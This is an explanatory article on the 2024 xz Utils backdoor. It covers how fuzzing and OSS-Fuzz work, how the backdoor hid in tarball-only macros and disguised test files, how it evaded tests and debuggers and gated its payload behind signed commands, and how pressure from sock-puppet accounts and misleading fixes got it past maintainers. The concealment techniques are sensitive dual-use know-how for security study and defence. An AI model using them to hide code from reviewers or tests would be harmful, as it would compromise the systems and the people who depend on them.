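# The xz Utils backdoor and the limits of automated testing against deliberate concealment

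## What are xz Utils, fuzzing and OSS-Fuzz?

In February and March 2024, a maintainer of xz Utils, a compression package present on most Linux systems, published two releases that added a backdoor to the remote-login server of some Linux distributions. OSS-Fuzz, a Google service that continuously tests open-source software, covered xz Utils at the time but did not flag the backdoor. Andres Freund (2024) disclosed it on a public security mailing list on 29 March, in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, after tracing slow logins on his Debian systems to it.

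### A compression library inside the login server

xz Utils makes files smaller without losing any of their content. A small group that included the programmer Lasse Collin started the project in 2005 under the name LZMA Utils, and Collin went on maintaining it as an unpaid hobby. Over the last decade, as Lins, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2024) recount in *On the critical path to implant backdoors*, Linux developers built it into layers that ordinary users never see: the package installers dpkg (Debian) and rpm (Red Hat), the squashfs file system, and the Linux kernel itself, which uses the format to unpack its own image at start-up.

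xz Utils has two main parts. Users type the command `xz` to compress or decompress a file. Other programs use liblzma, a library of compiled code that they load into their own memory, so their developers don't have to write compression routines. When Linux starts a program, it loads the libraries the program needs, and then the libraries those libraries need. Once loaded, liblzma's code runs with the program's privileges and can read and change the program's memory, even if the program never compresses anything.

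The compression library liblzma matters for remote logins because some distributions ship a version of sshd, the OpenSSH server program, that loads it. sshd accepts logins over the network and starts with full administrator rights. OpenSSH does not itself use liblzma. But many distributions start background services through a manager called systemd, and a service can notify systemd when it is ready. Freund, who develops the PostgreSQL database at Microsoft, explained that Debian and several other distributions patch OpenSSH so that sshd sends this notice. To do so, the patched sshd loads the library libsystemd, which depends on liblzma.

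The combination of OpenSSH and xz Utils existed only on the finished system. OpenSSH's developers do not ship it, and someone testing xz Utils alone has no particular reason to start a login server.

### From source code to installed package

Developers of an open-source project keep their source code in a repository, a public store that records each change with its author and date. To publish a version, a maintainer makes a release tarball, a single archive file with everything needed to build the program. GitHub, which hosted xz Utils, automatically generates some archives from the repository. Lins and colleagues note that for the xz releases, the maintainer also uploaded four more archives by hand, with signature files.

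The hand-made tarball normally differs from the repository, so a mismatch is not suspicious in itself. Projects like xz Utils use tools that generate a long script named `configure` and supporting macro files. Maintainers traditionally leave these generated files out of the repository but include them in the tarball, so that people can build the program without the tools.

A distribution's packager then takes the tarball and builds from it, in roughly this order:

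1. The build machine runs `configure`, which examines the processor, the compiler and the available features, and writes the instructions for compiling.
2. The compiler follows those instructions and turns the source into binary code.
3. The packaging tool wraps the binaries into a package, which users download and install without ever seeing the source.

The first step runs `configure`, a program that can freely change what the compiler does next. The attacker exploited this with one line in a macro file, which started a hidden script at the end of `configure`. Freund found that line in the tarballs but not in the repository. According to Hackaday's *Security Alert* (2024), somebody looking at the repository would have noticed nothing wrong, although two files there, disguised as test data, held most of the malicious code.

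### How a fuzzer works

Fuzzing tests software with a program, called a fuzzer, that generates a very large number of inputs, runs the software on each and checks for signs of failure. Unlike in an ordinary test, a developer doesn't have to pick each input and write down the right answer. Early fuzzers fed random data to Unix utilities to see which ones crashed. Most current fuzzers are coverage-guided, which means they record which parts of the code each input reaches and use that record to choose what to try next.

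A small parser that reads records from a file illustrates the steps. Each record starts with a letter for its type (`C` for a comment, `N` for a name), followed by a byte that gives the length of the text, then the text.

```c
void read_record(const uint8_t *data, size_t size) {
    char name[16];
    if (size < 2 || data[0] != 'N') return;  // not a name: skip it
    size_t n = data[1];                      // length the file declares
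    if (n > size - 2) return;                // less text than declared
    memcpy(name, data + 2, n);               // missing: a check that n <= 16
    store_name(name, n);
}
```

The programmer checked that the file holds as much text as it declares, but forgot to check that the text fits into the 16 bytes set aside for it. A 20-byte name overwrites the next 4 bytes in memory.

The fuzzer cannot call this function directly. It needs a harness, a few lines that accept an arbitrary string of bytes and pass it to the code under test. It also does better with some seed inputs, and Google's *Ideal integration with OSS-Fuzz* emphasizes their quality. Say the only seed is a comment record, `C`, 3, `hey`. The fuzzer makes small random changes, or mutations: it flips a bit, deletes a byte, repeats a stretch. Most of the resulting inputs make the parser exit at the first check, as the seed did,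 and the fuzzer discards them. Then one mutation turns `C` into `N`. The parser now runs lines that no earlier input had reached, so the fuzzer saves this input and starts mutating it too. Another mutation sets the length byte to 200, the parser takes the exit for truncated text for the first time, and the fuzzer saves that input as well. The next steps run no new code, so the fuzzer has to try many more mutations before some input both declares 20 bytes and has 20 bytes.

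A fuzzer can need far fewer tries to find a bug if it saves inputs that reach new code. The manual for *libFuzzer*, a widely used fuzzer from the LLVM compiler project, gives the example of a function that crashes only if its input starts with `HI!`. A random guess at those three bytes has a one in 256³ chance of being right, or about one in 16.8 million. In the manual's logged run, libFuzzer reached new code at the 144th, 157th, 1,345th and 1,696th inputs and triggered the crash soon after the 1,832nd.

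The function in that example compares one character at a time, which helps the fuzzer. If a program compares four or eight bytes at once, a nearly correct guess reaches no more code than a completely wrong one, and older fuzzers got stuck there. *ROSA* (Kokkonis, Marcozzi and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways newer fuzzers get past this. They either split the comparison into single bytes, or work out which bytes of the input the program is comparing and copy in the expected value. A modern fuzzer can therefore find a fixed password hidden in the code.

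To find a bug, a fuzzer must reach the faulty line and also have an oracle, a rule for deciding that something went wrong. The usual oracle is a crash. By default, LLVM's libFuzzer also reports an input that takes more than 1,200 seconds or about two gigabytes of memory to process. The length bug might escape all of these checks, since a program that overwrites 4 stray bytes will often keep running with no visible error.

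Sanitizers exist for that situation. With LLVM's *AddressSanitizer*, for example, the compiler inserts extra checks into the program, and a companion library monitors memory while it runs. If the program reads or writes outside the memory set aside for a variable, or uses memory it has already released, AddressSanitizer stops it immediately and prints a report. It would therefore stop the program at the 17th byte of the name. The program typically runs at half speed, which is acceptable in testing but rarely on a production server.

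A developer can also write a stricter oracle into the harness, but someone has to think of the rule first. For a compressor, the harness can compress the input, decompress the result and stop the program if the output differs from the original input. Fuzzing can find logic errors as well as memory errors, and Google's *OSS-Fuzz* (2017) lists an arithmetic error in the encryption library OpenSSL among its early finds.

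A fuzzer tests only the functions that its harness calls, directly or indirectly, however long it runs. Google (2024) reported 26 vulnerabilities found after language models wrote new or improved harnesses for existing projects. One was in OpenSSL, and SC Media reported that it had gone unnoticed for about 20 years despite hundreds of thousands of hours of fuzzing. According to Google, fuzzing with the old harnesses could not have found it.

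### What OSS-Fuzz adds

Fuzzing works best when it runs for a long time and restarts after every code change, but few volunteer projects have the machines for that. Google launched OSS-Fuzz in 2016 to do it for them at no charge. A project qualifies under the rules in Google's *Accepting New Projects* if it has a significant user base or is critical to the world's IT infrastructure.

Google's *Architecture* page describes how OSS-Fuzz works. A maintainer or outside volunteer writes the harnesses, which Google calls fuzz targets, and a developer submits the build settings. Google's machines then build the project and run the fuzzers. When they find a bug, they automatically file a report and copy in the project's owners. After the developers fix the bug, OSS-Fuzz verifies the fix. The report becomes public then or after 90 days, whichever comes first.

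Google's *new project guide* lists three files that hold a project's settings: `project.yaml` for metadata such as contact addresses, a `Dockerfile` for the build environment, and `build.sh` for the build itself. *OVS Fuzzing Infrastructure*, from the developers of the software network switch Open vSwitch, describes a setup in which the `Dockerfile` and build script are in Google's repository and Google's machines fetch the source every day from the project's GitHub mirror. With such a setup, OSS-Fuzz tests the current state of the repository, not the tarball from which the distributions build. This is the right choice for catching honest mistakes early, and Google said in 2017 that OSS-Fuzz often caught new faults within hours of their being introduced.

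Google supplies the machines for OSS-Fuzz, and each project decides what to test and how to build it. The project's main contact must be an established contributor. A service for a thousand projects probably could not work any other way, but it depends on trusting maintainers. In 2023, the account behind the backdoor used its maintainer status to get one of xz's OSS-Fuzz settings changed.

According to Google's main *OSS-Fuzz* page, the service had helped find and fix over 13,000 vulnerabilities and 50,000 bugs across 1,000 projects by May 2025. Google has since begun attaching AI-written patches to some of the reports. *From Finding to Fixing* (Kilian and Ingram, 2026), which announced the change, also claims a false-positive rate near zero. The claim is Google's own, but it is believable because a sanitizer checks only for narrowly defined errors, such as a write outside the allotted memory,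 and is almost never mistaken when it reports one.

### Bugs, backdoors and what a test needs

The length bug came from a programmer's oversight. Nobody chose which inputs trigger it, so a broad search has a fair chance of finding one.

A backdoor is a hidden function that lets anyone who knows its trigger gain access or produce behaviour that others cannot. The trigger is the input or circumstance that activates the hidden code, and the payload is what the code then does. In xz Utils, the trigger was a login attempt that only the holder of a particular private key could produce, and the payload ran that person's commands on the server without a completed login. The attacker chooses the trigger, can study the project's tests beforehand, and wants the program to keep working normally for everyone else. A backdoor differs from a bug in being deliberate, which the code does not always reveal.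 An attacker can plant a memory error that looks accidental, but a fuzzer will catch it as readily as a real accident, so a careful attacker has little reason to use one.

Suppose that a developer repairs the length check in the parser and slips in a line that grants administrator rights when the name is `kestrel7`. A modern fuzzer will probably find those eight characters. The line will run and grant the rights, but the fuzzer will move on to the next input because nothing crashed and no memory rule was broken. Kokkonis and colleagues point out that a well-written backdoor in a real program should not crash when triggered, so a fuzzer that looks for crashes cannot detect it.

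Suppose the added line first checks the name of the running program and does nothing unless that name is sshd. The program has a different name inside the harness, so the code that grants the rights will never run, no matter how many inputs the fuzzer tries. Even an oracle that could detect an unearned privilege would not catch the backdoor, because no privilege is granted during the test.

Any test, whether a fuzzer or a set of handwritten cases, can therefore find a fault only if it runs the faulty code under conditions in which the fault takes effect and detects that the result is wrong. With the length bug, mutation and coverage lead the fuzzer to trigger the fault, and AddressSanitizer detects it. The fuzzer also runs the faulty code in the `kestrel7` example but does not detect that the result is wrong, and in the sshd example it never runs the faulty code.

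## How did the backdoor keep itself from being run or seen?

The xz Utils backdoor had more than a dozen conditions for running, which the attacker spread across the package build, the start of sshd and the login itself. If a condition failed, the malicious code stopped without an error message, and the user still had a working compression library or login server.

### A macro file that only the tarballs contained

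The line Freund found in the tarballs was in a file named `build-to-host.m4`. The GNU project publishes a harmless file of that name for generating `configure` scripts, but the xz repository did not use it. According to Lasse Collin's page on the incident, *xz backdoor*, his co-maintainer, an account named Jia Tan, created and signed the tarballs of both backdoored versions, 5.6.0 and 5.6.1.

Russ Cox compared the attacker's file with GNU's in *The xz attack shell script* (2024). The attacker had raised the file's version number from 3 to 30 and extended the copyright line to 2024, so it looked like a newer version. The other changes were obscure, but so is most code of this type, and Cox thought they would have looked fairly plausible to anyone who checked.

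One of those changes searched the whole source tree for a file containing a certain pattern of `#` signs and letters. Only one file matched, so the macro didn't need to include its name. Another change undid a simple swap of characters in that file, decompressed it with the `xz` command and ran the result as a script.

Published accounts differ on which tarballs contained the malicious macro. *XZ backdoor story*, on Kaspersky's Securelist site, says that it came only with downloads from xz.tukaani.org, a site that Jia Tan controlled. Freund also found it in the archives on GitHub's release page, except for those generated automatically from the repository. Freund's account is more specific, and it fits how the attack worked, since the repository did not contain the macro.

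### Test files that no test used

The search pattern led to `bad-3-corrupt_lzma2.xz`. On 23 February 2024, the day before the release of 5.6.0, the Jia Tan account had added this file and `good-large_compressed.lzma` to a directory of sample files for testing the decompressor.

The test directory was a good hiding place because developers of a decompressor keep damaged files to test how it handles damaged input. According to the directory's notes, written long before Jia Tan joined, people had made many of the samples by hand in a hex editor, and there was no better source for them than the files themselves. A reviewer therefore could not expect to read a new sample, or to regenerate it and compare the two.

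The first file was corrupt, as its description said. It had three compressed sections. The first and third were valid and held only the words "Hello" and "World" between `#` signs. The attacker had damaged the middle one by swapping a few byte values for others. It decompressed into a short shell script once those values were swapped back.

That script opened the second file, a valid compressed file full of padding. It threw away 1,024 bytes, kept the next 2,048, and repeated this until it had 33,492 bytes in version 5.6.0 and 33,707 in 5.6.1. These bytes held a longer script, disguised with a substitution cipher, and an object file, which is compiled machine code ready for a linker to merge into a program. The attacker had compressed the object file, which was about 88 kilobytes unpacked, and encrypted it with a variant of the old RC4 cipher. Cox remarks that the object file would have looked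 suspicious if the attacker had checked it into the repository directly.

Freund noticed that no test in 5.6.0 used either file. Even a test that did would not have run the hidden scripts, because it would only have decompressed the data and compared the result with what the developers expected. The scripts could run only when another program passed them to a shell, which the altered macro did.

Version 5.6.1 also had a way to update the attack. The longer script searched the test files for certain marker strings and would run whatever it found between them, though no file contained those markers yet. Cox infers that the attacker wanted to be able to change the scripts later by adding a new test file, which would attract less attention than rewriting an old one.

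### Conditions during the build

The longer script ran twice. The first time, at the end of `configure`, it checked whether the build met its conditions and, if so, added a few lines to the Makefile, which contains the instructions for compiling liblzma. Those lines ran the script again during compilation, when it unpacked the object file.

Before it touched the Makefile, the script required:

- an x86-64 Linux system,
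- the gcc compiler and the GNU linker,
- a build of liblzma as a shared library, with ifunc support turned on,
- the original wording of several source files and Makefile lines that it meant to edit,
- a Debian or RPM package build, which it recognised by a file called `debian/rules` or by a variable that RPM sets.

Most of these requirements were technical. The object file contained x86-64 machine code, for example, and could not have run on another processor. The check for a package build was different, because the same code would presumably have worked in a library compiled by hand. Freund thought this check was likely meant to make the problem harder for investigators to reproduce. It also kept the backdoor out of developers' everyday builds.

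The dependence on exact wording made the attack fragile. Collin renamed one of the source files during an ordinary clean-up in January 2024, and Cox assumes that this broke a version of the backdoor then in development. The attacker also made mistakes. One of the checks for Linux that appeared in 5.6.1 lacked two spaces and never had any effect.

On its second run, the script sent an edited copy of `crc64_fast.c` straight to the compiler and left the original unchanged, so a developer who opened it afterwards would have found nothing wrong. The script merged the malicious object file into the output and had the compiler record the original file's name in the debugging information. Then it deleted its temporary files. If any step failed, it restored the genuine object files and the build continued.

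### From a checksum function to the login code

The edited copy differed from the original at a point where liblzma uses ifunc, which Lins and colleagues describe as a GNU feature that lets developers supply several versions of a function and choose one at run time. A small resolver function makes the choice. It is called at start-up by the dynamic loader, the part of Linux that loads libraries into a program. liblzma has a fast and a slow version of its CRC function, which computes a checksum used to detect damaged data. The fast version needs certain processor instructions, so the resolver first checks whether the processor supports them.

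liblzma had only recently acquired ifunc. *Wolves in the Repository* (2025) traces the feature to a change of 22 June 2023, for which the stated reason was a small gain in speed.

The attacker replaced the resolver's call to `__get_cpuid`, which queries the processor, with a call to `_get_cpuid`, a function from the hidden object file with one fewer underscore in its name. The replacement gave the correct answer about the processor, so liblzma still picked the right version of the checksum, but it could first run other code at a moment very useful to the attacker.

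A program keeps a table with the addresses of the library functions it calls, and the loader fills the table in. Distributions commonly have the loader fill in the whole table at start-up and then make it read-only, so that nobody can exploit a memory bug later to redirect the program's calls. sshd works this way. A resolver runs before the table becomes read-only, and the attacker used that interval as follows:

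1. The loader calls the resolver for the 32-bit checksum. The attacker's function adds one to a counter and returns the normal answer.
2. The loader calls the resolver for the 64-bit checksum. The counter now stands at 1, so the hidden code starts and examines the program it is in.
3. If the program qualifies, the hidden code reads through the lists of function names in memory to find the ones it needs. This is the slow step that made logins sluggish.
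4. The loader has not yet filled in sshd's own table, so the hidden code installs an audit hook, a function that the loader calls each time it looks up an address. The loader offers such hooks so that developers can monitor its work.
5. When the loader reaches a function called `RSA_public_decrypt`, the hidden code writes its own address into sshd's table instead. It then removes the audit hook, and the loader makes the table read-only.

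Despite its name, `RSA_public_decrypt` verifies signatures made with RSA, a common type of cryptographic key. Once the backdoor was in place, sshd called the attacker's function whenever it had to verify an RSA signature during a login. The backdoor did not change OpenSSH's own code on disk.

The attacker also made the object file hard to read. According to Securelist, names such as `RSA_public_decrypt` did not appear in it as text. Instead, the code used a compact lookup structure to convert each name it found in memory to a number, which it compared with a stored one. Searching the library for suspicious words would therefore have found little. Some calls appeared to request memory through liblzma's normal allocation function, `lzma_alloc`, but looked up the addresses of other functions. Many labels in the object file imitated liblzma's own, and the attacker removed them in 5.6.1.

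### Conditions when sshd starts

Freund worked out the start-up conditions by starting sshd in different ways and timing it. Others later read them from the machine code, notably the security company Binarly in *liblzma.so infection* (2024). The two methods gave largely the same results.

The hidden code continued only if the program that had loaded it was `/usr/sbin/sshd`. Many other programs load liblzma, including the `xz` command, and in all of them the code stopped at this check. Securelist gives the path as `/usr/bin/sshd`, probably by mistake, since Freund's tests and a memory dump in Binarly's analysis both show `/usr/sbin/sshd`. Binarly adds that sshd had to be started with at least one argument, which could not be `-d`, the option for OpenSSH's debugging mode.

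Most of the other conditions concerned environment variables, which are named values that a program inherits from whatever started it. The hidden code stopped if `TERM`, which gives the type of terminal, had a value. `TERM` normally has a value when a person types commands in a terminal window but not when the system starts a service at boot. An sshd started at boot would therefore meet this condition, but a developer who started the same sshd by hand to investigate a problem would see it behave normally, as Freund did at first. Binarly's list also includes `DISPLAY` and `WAYLAND_DISPLAY`, which indicate a graphical desktop, and several variables, such as `LD_DEBUG` and `LD_PROFILE`, that make the loader report on its work. A developer would use those to find out why a program starts slowly.

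Freund also believed that `LANG`, the language setting, had to be set, but he had tested it in an otherwise empty environment and so could not tell whether any variable would do. Jakub Wilk (2024), replying on the same mailing list, tried a meaningless variable named `X`. sshd took 0.345 seconds with `X` set and 0.009 seconds with no variables, so the backdoor evidently needed only a non-empty environment.

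No one has fully explained one string in the code, `yolAbejyiejuvnup=Evjtgvsh5okmkAvj`. Solar Designer (2024), also on the list, called it a "kill switch" because the backdoor stays inactive if the string is in sshd's environment. An attacker might use this to protect their own machines. Securelist describes it as the only variable that the code looks for, which cannot be right because `TERM` and `LD_DEBUG` had the same effect in Freund's tests. Binarly also suspected a kill switch but found no reference to the string elsewhere in the code, and found that any entry in the backdoor's list of encoded strings would also keep the backdoor inactive if the entry contained no spaces.

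Finally, the code checked for debuggers. To pause a program at a chosen function, a debugger often overwrites the function's first instruction with a breakpoint. In *XZ Backdoor Analysis and symbol mapping*, the pseudonymous reverse engineer smx-smx found that all the malicious functions began with the same instruction and that the code checked whether it was still there. Freund reported that the code seemed to detect the debugger rr, but detected gdb only in some situations.

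### The signature on the command

On a server that met all these conditions, the attacker's function ran during ordinary logins with RSA keys. It still did nothing harmful unless the person logging in sent a command with a valid signature.

The attacker could send a command inside an RSA key by replacing the key's modulus, a very large number, with an encrypted message. OpenSSH accepts certificates that carry a public key of the sender's choice, and it checks a certificate's signature before deciding whether to let the sender in. So anyone who can reach the server can get a key they made to the attacker's function.

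According to Securelist's *XZ backdoor: Hook analysis*, the function then computed a small number from three fields at the start of the modulus and continued only if the result was between 0 and 3, which would almost never happen with an ordinary key. Next it decrypted the rest with ChaCha20, a standard cipher. The encryption gave little protection against outsiders because the library contained the information needed for decryption. The function then kept outsiders from using the backdoor by checking a signature made with Ed448, a scheme in which only the holder of a private key can sign a message, but anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature.

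The cryptographer Filippo Valsorda first reported the backdoor's use of Ed448 in a preliminary account, which Alexander Patrakov (2024) copied to the mailing list the day after Freund's disclosure. Securelist later confirmed this by analyzing the code. It also found the public key, which the attacker had scattered over 456 ordinary machine instructions, one bit in each. Those 456 bits make 57 bytes, the length of an Ed448 public key.

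The signature covered both the command and a fingerprint of the server's own key, so someone who recorded the attacker's login to one server could not reuse the data to get into another.

With a valid signature, the attacker could run any system command, usually with full administrator rights, or have sshd accept any password or a fake key. The backdoor could also suppress log entries and rewrite the record of a successful login as a failed one. Without a valid signature, the function passed the key to the genuine `RSA_public_decrypt` and returned its result, as smx-smx shows. Ordinary logins therefore succeeded or failed as they would on a clean server. Valsorda concluded from this that unless somebody found a bug in the backdoor, nobody could write a scanner that reliably detected it over the network.

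### What a developer's tests would have reached

| Stage | Condition | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Hand-made tarball with the altered macro file | Builds from the repository or from GitHub's automatic archives |
| Build | x86-64 Linux | Other processors and operating systems |
| Build | gcc and the GNU linker | Builds with other tools, such as the Clang compiler |
| Build | Shared library, ifunc turned on | Static-only builds and builds without ifunc |
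| Build | Source files and Makefile worded as expected | Source trees that someone has changed in those places |
| Build | Debian or RPM package build | Developers' ordinary builds |
| Build | Function addresses filled in at start-up | Builds that postpone this until the first call |
| Start | Program path is `/usr/sbin/sshd` | The `xz` command, test programs and all other users of liblzma |
| Start | At least one argument, and not `-d` | sshd in debugging mode |
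| Start | Some environment variable present, but not `TERM`, `DISPLAY` and similar ones | sshd started by hand from a terminal or desktop |
| Start | No `LD_DEBUG`, `LD_PROFILE` and similar variables | Runs that use the loader's diagnostics |
| Start | No breakpoints or other signs of a debugger | Some debugging sessions |
| Login | RSA key with a well-formed hidden command | Ordinary logins |
| Login | Valid Ed448 signature for this server | Anyone without the private key, and replays of old commands |

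Suppose a developer clones the repository in early March 2024, compiles xz Utils on an x86-64 Linux machine and runs the test suite. The clone includes both doctored test files but not the altered macro, so the backdoor is ruled out at the first row of the table. `configure` never searches for the hidden script, and the compiler builds a clean liblzma, so every test passes.

A more careful developer might download the 5.6.0 tarball to test what users will actually get. This time the macro runs the hidden script, and the processor, compiler and linker all meet the script's conditions. But this is an ordinary build in a home directory, with no `debian/rules` file and no RPM variable, so the script exits before editing the Makefile, and the library is again built without the backdoor.

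The developer could also build a real Debian package from the tarball and run the tests against its library, which does contain the backdoor. When a test program loads the library, the loader calls the two resolvers, and some of the malicious code runs for the first time in these attempts. It stops because the program is not `/usr/sbin/sshd`. The checksums are correct, the files decompress correctly, and the tests pass.

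To get past that point, the developer has to install the package and test a login server, which a compression project has no obvious reason to do. If the developer starts sshd from a terminal, the `TERM` environment variable is set and the code stops again. If the system starts sshd as a service, the code redirects `RSA_public_decrypt`, and a login with the developer's RSA key passes through the attacker's function. That login succeeds, though it takes about half a second longer than it should, and a login with the wrong key still fails.

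*MergeShuffle* (2026) describes a tool that rebuilds libraries from the code a user needs. In one experiment, the researchers ran an SSH server with the compromised liblzma, logged in normally, and rebuilt the library from the code that login had used. Normal logins still worked with the rebuilt library, but the backdoor connection failed. At least some of the code the attacker needed was therefore not used in an ordinary login, even though the backdoor was active on the server.

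## How did it pass human review and the distributions' checks?

The owner of the Jia Tan account contributed to xz Utils for more than two years before publishing a backdoored version. By February 2024, Lasse Collin had made this person a co-maintainer who could change the repository and publish releases. The distributions therefore received version 5.6.0 from the person who normally sent them new versions.

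### From first patch to first release

Whoever used the name Jia Tan opened the GitHub account in January 2021 and sent a first patch, or proposed change, to the xz mailing list on 29 October. The patch added a settings file for text editors. A second patch, a month later, fixed an apparent problem with reproducible builds. Russ Cox, who compiled the *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), found nothing wrong with these patches or the ones that followed, even in hindsight.

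The complaints began in late April 2022, when someone signing as Jigar Kumar wrote to the mailing list that one of Jia Tan's patches was still waiting and that patches there took years. Collin had already accepted four of Jia Tan's patches. On 19 May, someone signing as Dennis Ens asked whether anyone still maintained the Java version of xz. Collin apologised the same day for being slow, and added that Jia Tan had been helping him outside the list and might get a bigger role.

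The messages then got harsher. Securelist's *Assessing the Y, and How, of the XZ Utils incident* reproduces six from Kumar, who wrote on 7 June that Collin, the maintainer, had lost interest. Collin replied that he had not, but that "my ability to care has been fairly limited", mostly because of long-term mental health issues. Two weeks later Ens used Collin's health to argue for handing over the project. Kumar asked Jia Tan, "Why can't you commit this yourself?" On 29 June Collin told the list that Jia Tan was "practically a co-maintainer already".

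The handover took another nine months:

- **28 October 2022:** Jia Tan joins the project's organisation on GitHub.
- **30 November 2022:** Collin redirects bug reports to an address that reaches both of them, and names both as maintainers in the README.
- **30 December 2022:** Jia Tan merges a batch of changes directly into the repository, which requires commit access.
- **11 January 2023:** Collin publishes 5.4.1, his last release before the attack.
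- **18 March 2023:** Jia Tan publishes 5.4.2. Two days later, the account's owner asks Google to send OSS-Fuzz reports to Jia Tan's address.

Kumar and Ens were probably invented. Cox cites the journalist Brian Krebs, who observed that many of the email addresses involved appear nowhere else on the internet, even in leaked databases, which often include addresses in ordinary use. But nobody has established who wrote the messages. Securelist suggests that the attacker could have been a small team, one person with several identities, or a team that manipulated a genuine contributor in early 2024. In the last case, the complaints of 2022 might have been a coincidence.

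Cox writes that the pressure worked, though it may only have sped things up, because Collin had mentioned a bigger role for Jia Tan before the harshest messages arrived. A common explanation is that an overworked volunteer was an easy target. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* argues that paid and unstressed maintainers also welcome outside help, so a patient attacker has a good chance in many projects.

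### What reviewers could see

Collin reviewed Jia Tan's work and found mistakes in it. After the attack he reviewed the account's commits (recorded changes to the repository) again and published his notes (2024). They mention a memory leak he had fixed in one of Jia Tan's tests and a change he had disliked and reverted within days. In February 2024, the month of the first backdoored release, he merged a large change to the decompressor after correcting a loop limit that was off by one. Such errors are easy to miss, so he was reading the source code carefully, but the attacker had put most of the backdoor outside it.

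The two doctored test files came without source, but the notes in their directory had led reviewers to expect that. In his review, Collin also corrects Freund's remark that no test in 5.6.0 used the files. The project's test script selects files by name pattern, so it ran a decompression test on both, but decompression alone could not trigger the hidden scripts.

The altered macro file's absence from the repository also had an innocent explanation. Jia Tan had added its name to `.gitignore`, a list of files that developers keep out of the repository. Collin still considers that change correct, because the standard build tools generate a file of that name along with several others.

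Collin once mentioned a dictionary size, which is a compression setting. By his account, in doing so he unknowingly gave Jia Tan a good excuse to update something in the backdoor code.

Distributions can also check the signature on a tarball, which shows who made it and that nobody has changed it since. That check would have succeeded for 5.6.0 and 5.6.1, because Jia Tan had signed both releases.

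One piece of sabotage was in plain text. Landlock is a Linux feature with which a program can restrict its own access to files, so that an attacker who takes over the program can do less damage. The `xz` command uses Landlock if the system has it. To find out, the build tools try to compile a tiny program that needs Landlock. In simplified form, the version that Jia Tan submitted in late February 2024 looked like this:

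```c
#include <linux/landlock.h>
#include <sys/prctl.h>
.
void my_sandbox(void) { /* calls that need Landlock */ }
```

The dot on the third line is a syntax error, so the program can't compile on any system. The build tools treat the failure as a sign that Landlock is missing and build `xz` without it. They print no warning, because the check also fails on older systems that do lack Landlock.

Loganaden Velvindron, who drew attention to the change on the security mailing list, quoted its description, in which Jia Tan presented it as a fix that made the test for Landlock more thorough. The repository lists Collin as the committer. Cox wondered whether someone had forged that entry, but Collin found no sign of forgery in any of the commits, so Collin most likely looked at the change and missed the dot.

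The error probably did little damage. Collin found it in `CMakeLists.txt`, which belongs to a separate build system, CMake, although Cox places it in the `configure` script. The Debian and RPM packages that carried the backdoor were built with `configure`, so they should have kept their sandbox. The error's purpose is also unclear, because Landlock protects the `xz` command, not sshd.

### The Valgrind errors

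Version 5.6.0 did produce a warning that developers noticed and investigated. Another project's tests had started to fail under Valgrind, a tool that runs a compiled program and reports memory errors, much as AddressSanitizer does but without recompiling. The tests failed because liblzma was writing to memory it should not have touched. On 4 March 2024, Richard W.M. Jones of Red Hat, who had helped bring the new version into Fedora, was looking into a report of the problem in Red Hat's bug tracker, *Invalid writes regression in liblzma.so* (2024).

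Jones first ran Valgrind over some of xz's own tests and saw no error. He didn't say why the error was absent, but a copy of xz compiled outside the packaging system would not have contained the backdoor. That afternoon he reproduced the error in a different project. The trace showed an invalid eight-byte write inside liblzma, reached through the function `_get_cpuid`.

That function was the entrance to the backdoor, and a developer saw its name within hours of looking into the problem. But the name was almost identical to that of the genuine function liblzma was supposed to call at that point, so the obvious explanation was a fault in the new ifunc code.

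There was also a real ifunc bug, which had caused crashes for Gentoo users since 24 February, although Gentoo's sshd does not load liblzma. Jia Tan fixed that bug on 5 March, apparently in earnest. On 8 March, Jia Tan changed the source code and claimed that this fixed the Valgrind errors. Cox calls the change a misdirection, because the real fix came the next day, when Jia Tan replaced the two test files that held the malicious code. Jia Tan's stated reason for replacing them was that the originals had used random data from one machine, and that a constant seed would make them easier to recreate. Jia Tan released 5.6.1 the same day, and the errors stopped.

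Anyone who had followed this would have credited the change of 8 March with fixing the error. A developer could have caught the deception by adding that change alone to 5.6.0, building a package and running Valgrind again. On Cox's account, the error should still have been there. But nobody had much reason to try, because the maintainer had offered a plausible diagnosis and a fix, and the test that had failed now passed. Developers can see from a crash or a memory error that something is wrong, but they still have to work out why, and here they relied on the attacker's explanation.

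The committer had discussed the supposed fixes on several mailing lists. Freund later thought this made it more likely that the committer was involved than that someone had broken into their system.

The attacker also used the Valgrind errors, which the backdoor had caused, to hurry the distributions into installing 5.6.1, a version that hid the backdoor better. On 25 March an account named Hans Jansen, which had supplied the ifunc patches in June 2023, asked Debian to adopt 5.6.1. Two accounts with similar email addresses backed the request within about a day, and both mentioned the errors. Thorsten Glaser of Debian objected to someone other than the package's maintainer making such a large update, and asked whether that maintainer was still active. One of the accounts replied that the maintainer had uploaded nothing for five years, that Fedora had fixed the bug weeks earlier, and that the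 repair mattered more than a policy debate. Debian updated to 5.6.1 on 27 March.

### Fedora's workaround

Fedora had dealt with the errors differently, as Jones (2024) described on its developers' mailing list. Jia Tan had been "very insistent" in emails that Fedora should take the new version, so Jones and his colleagues built 5.6.0 for Fedora 40, which was close to release, and for Fedora 41, which was still in development. After the Valgrind reports, they told Jia Tan about the errors and rebuilt both packages with ifunc turned off, since the errors seemed to involve it.

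Building without ifunc removed both the errors and the backdoor, because the attacker's script adds nothing to such a build. When 5.6.1 came out, Fedora 41 adopted it and turned ifunc back on, which restored the backdoor. Fedora 40 was by then frozen for its beta test and kept the rebuilt 5.6.0, and Jones says that they "got lucky" with it. Some users of Fedora 40's test version had still installed a build made before the workaround, which fits Red Hat's announcement on 29 March that the beta had shipped the backdoor.

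Fedora was lucky in the sense that nobody suspected an attack when it turned off the feature involved in an unexplained error. But turning off such a feature is a sound habit, and here it only made a checksum slightly slower. It worked against the backdoor because it did not depend on anyone's explanation of the error. Fedora 41 lost the protection as soon as its packagers accepted the upstream fix.

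Jones thought it very unlikely that his team would have found the attacker's code even if they had spent days examining the release tarball, because it was so well disguised.

### What the project's history adds

*Wolves in the Repository* examines the whole record of 1,020 commits, nearly 3,000 GitHub events and 307 mailing-list messages, whereas most accounts of the attack pick out the suspicious events. It counts only eight malicious commits, all from 2024. Measured by lines changed, most of Jia Tan's work was on documentation and translations, which took little effort, attracted little scrutiny and kept the account active. Jia Tan also reviewed other people's code, and did it reasonably well even when the code was complicated. Jia Tan gradually took over making announcements, publishing releases and answering users' questions.

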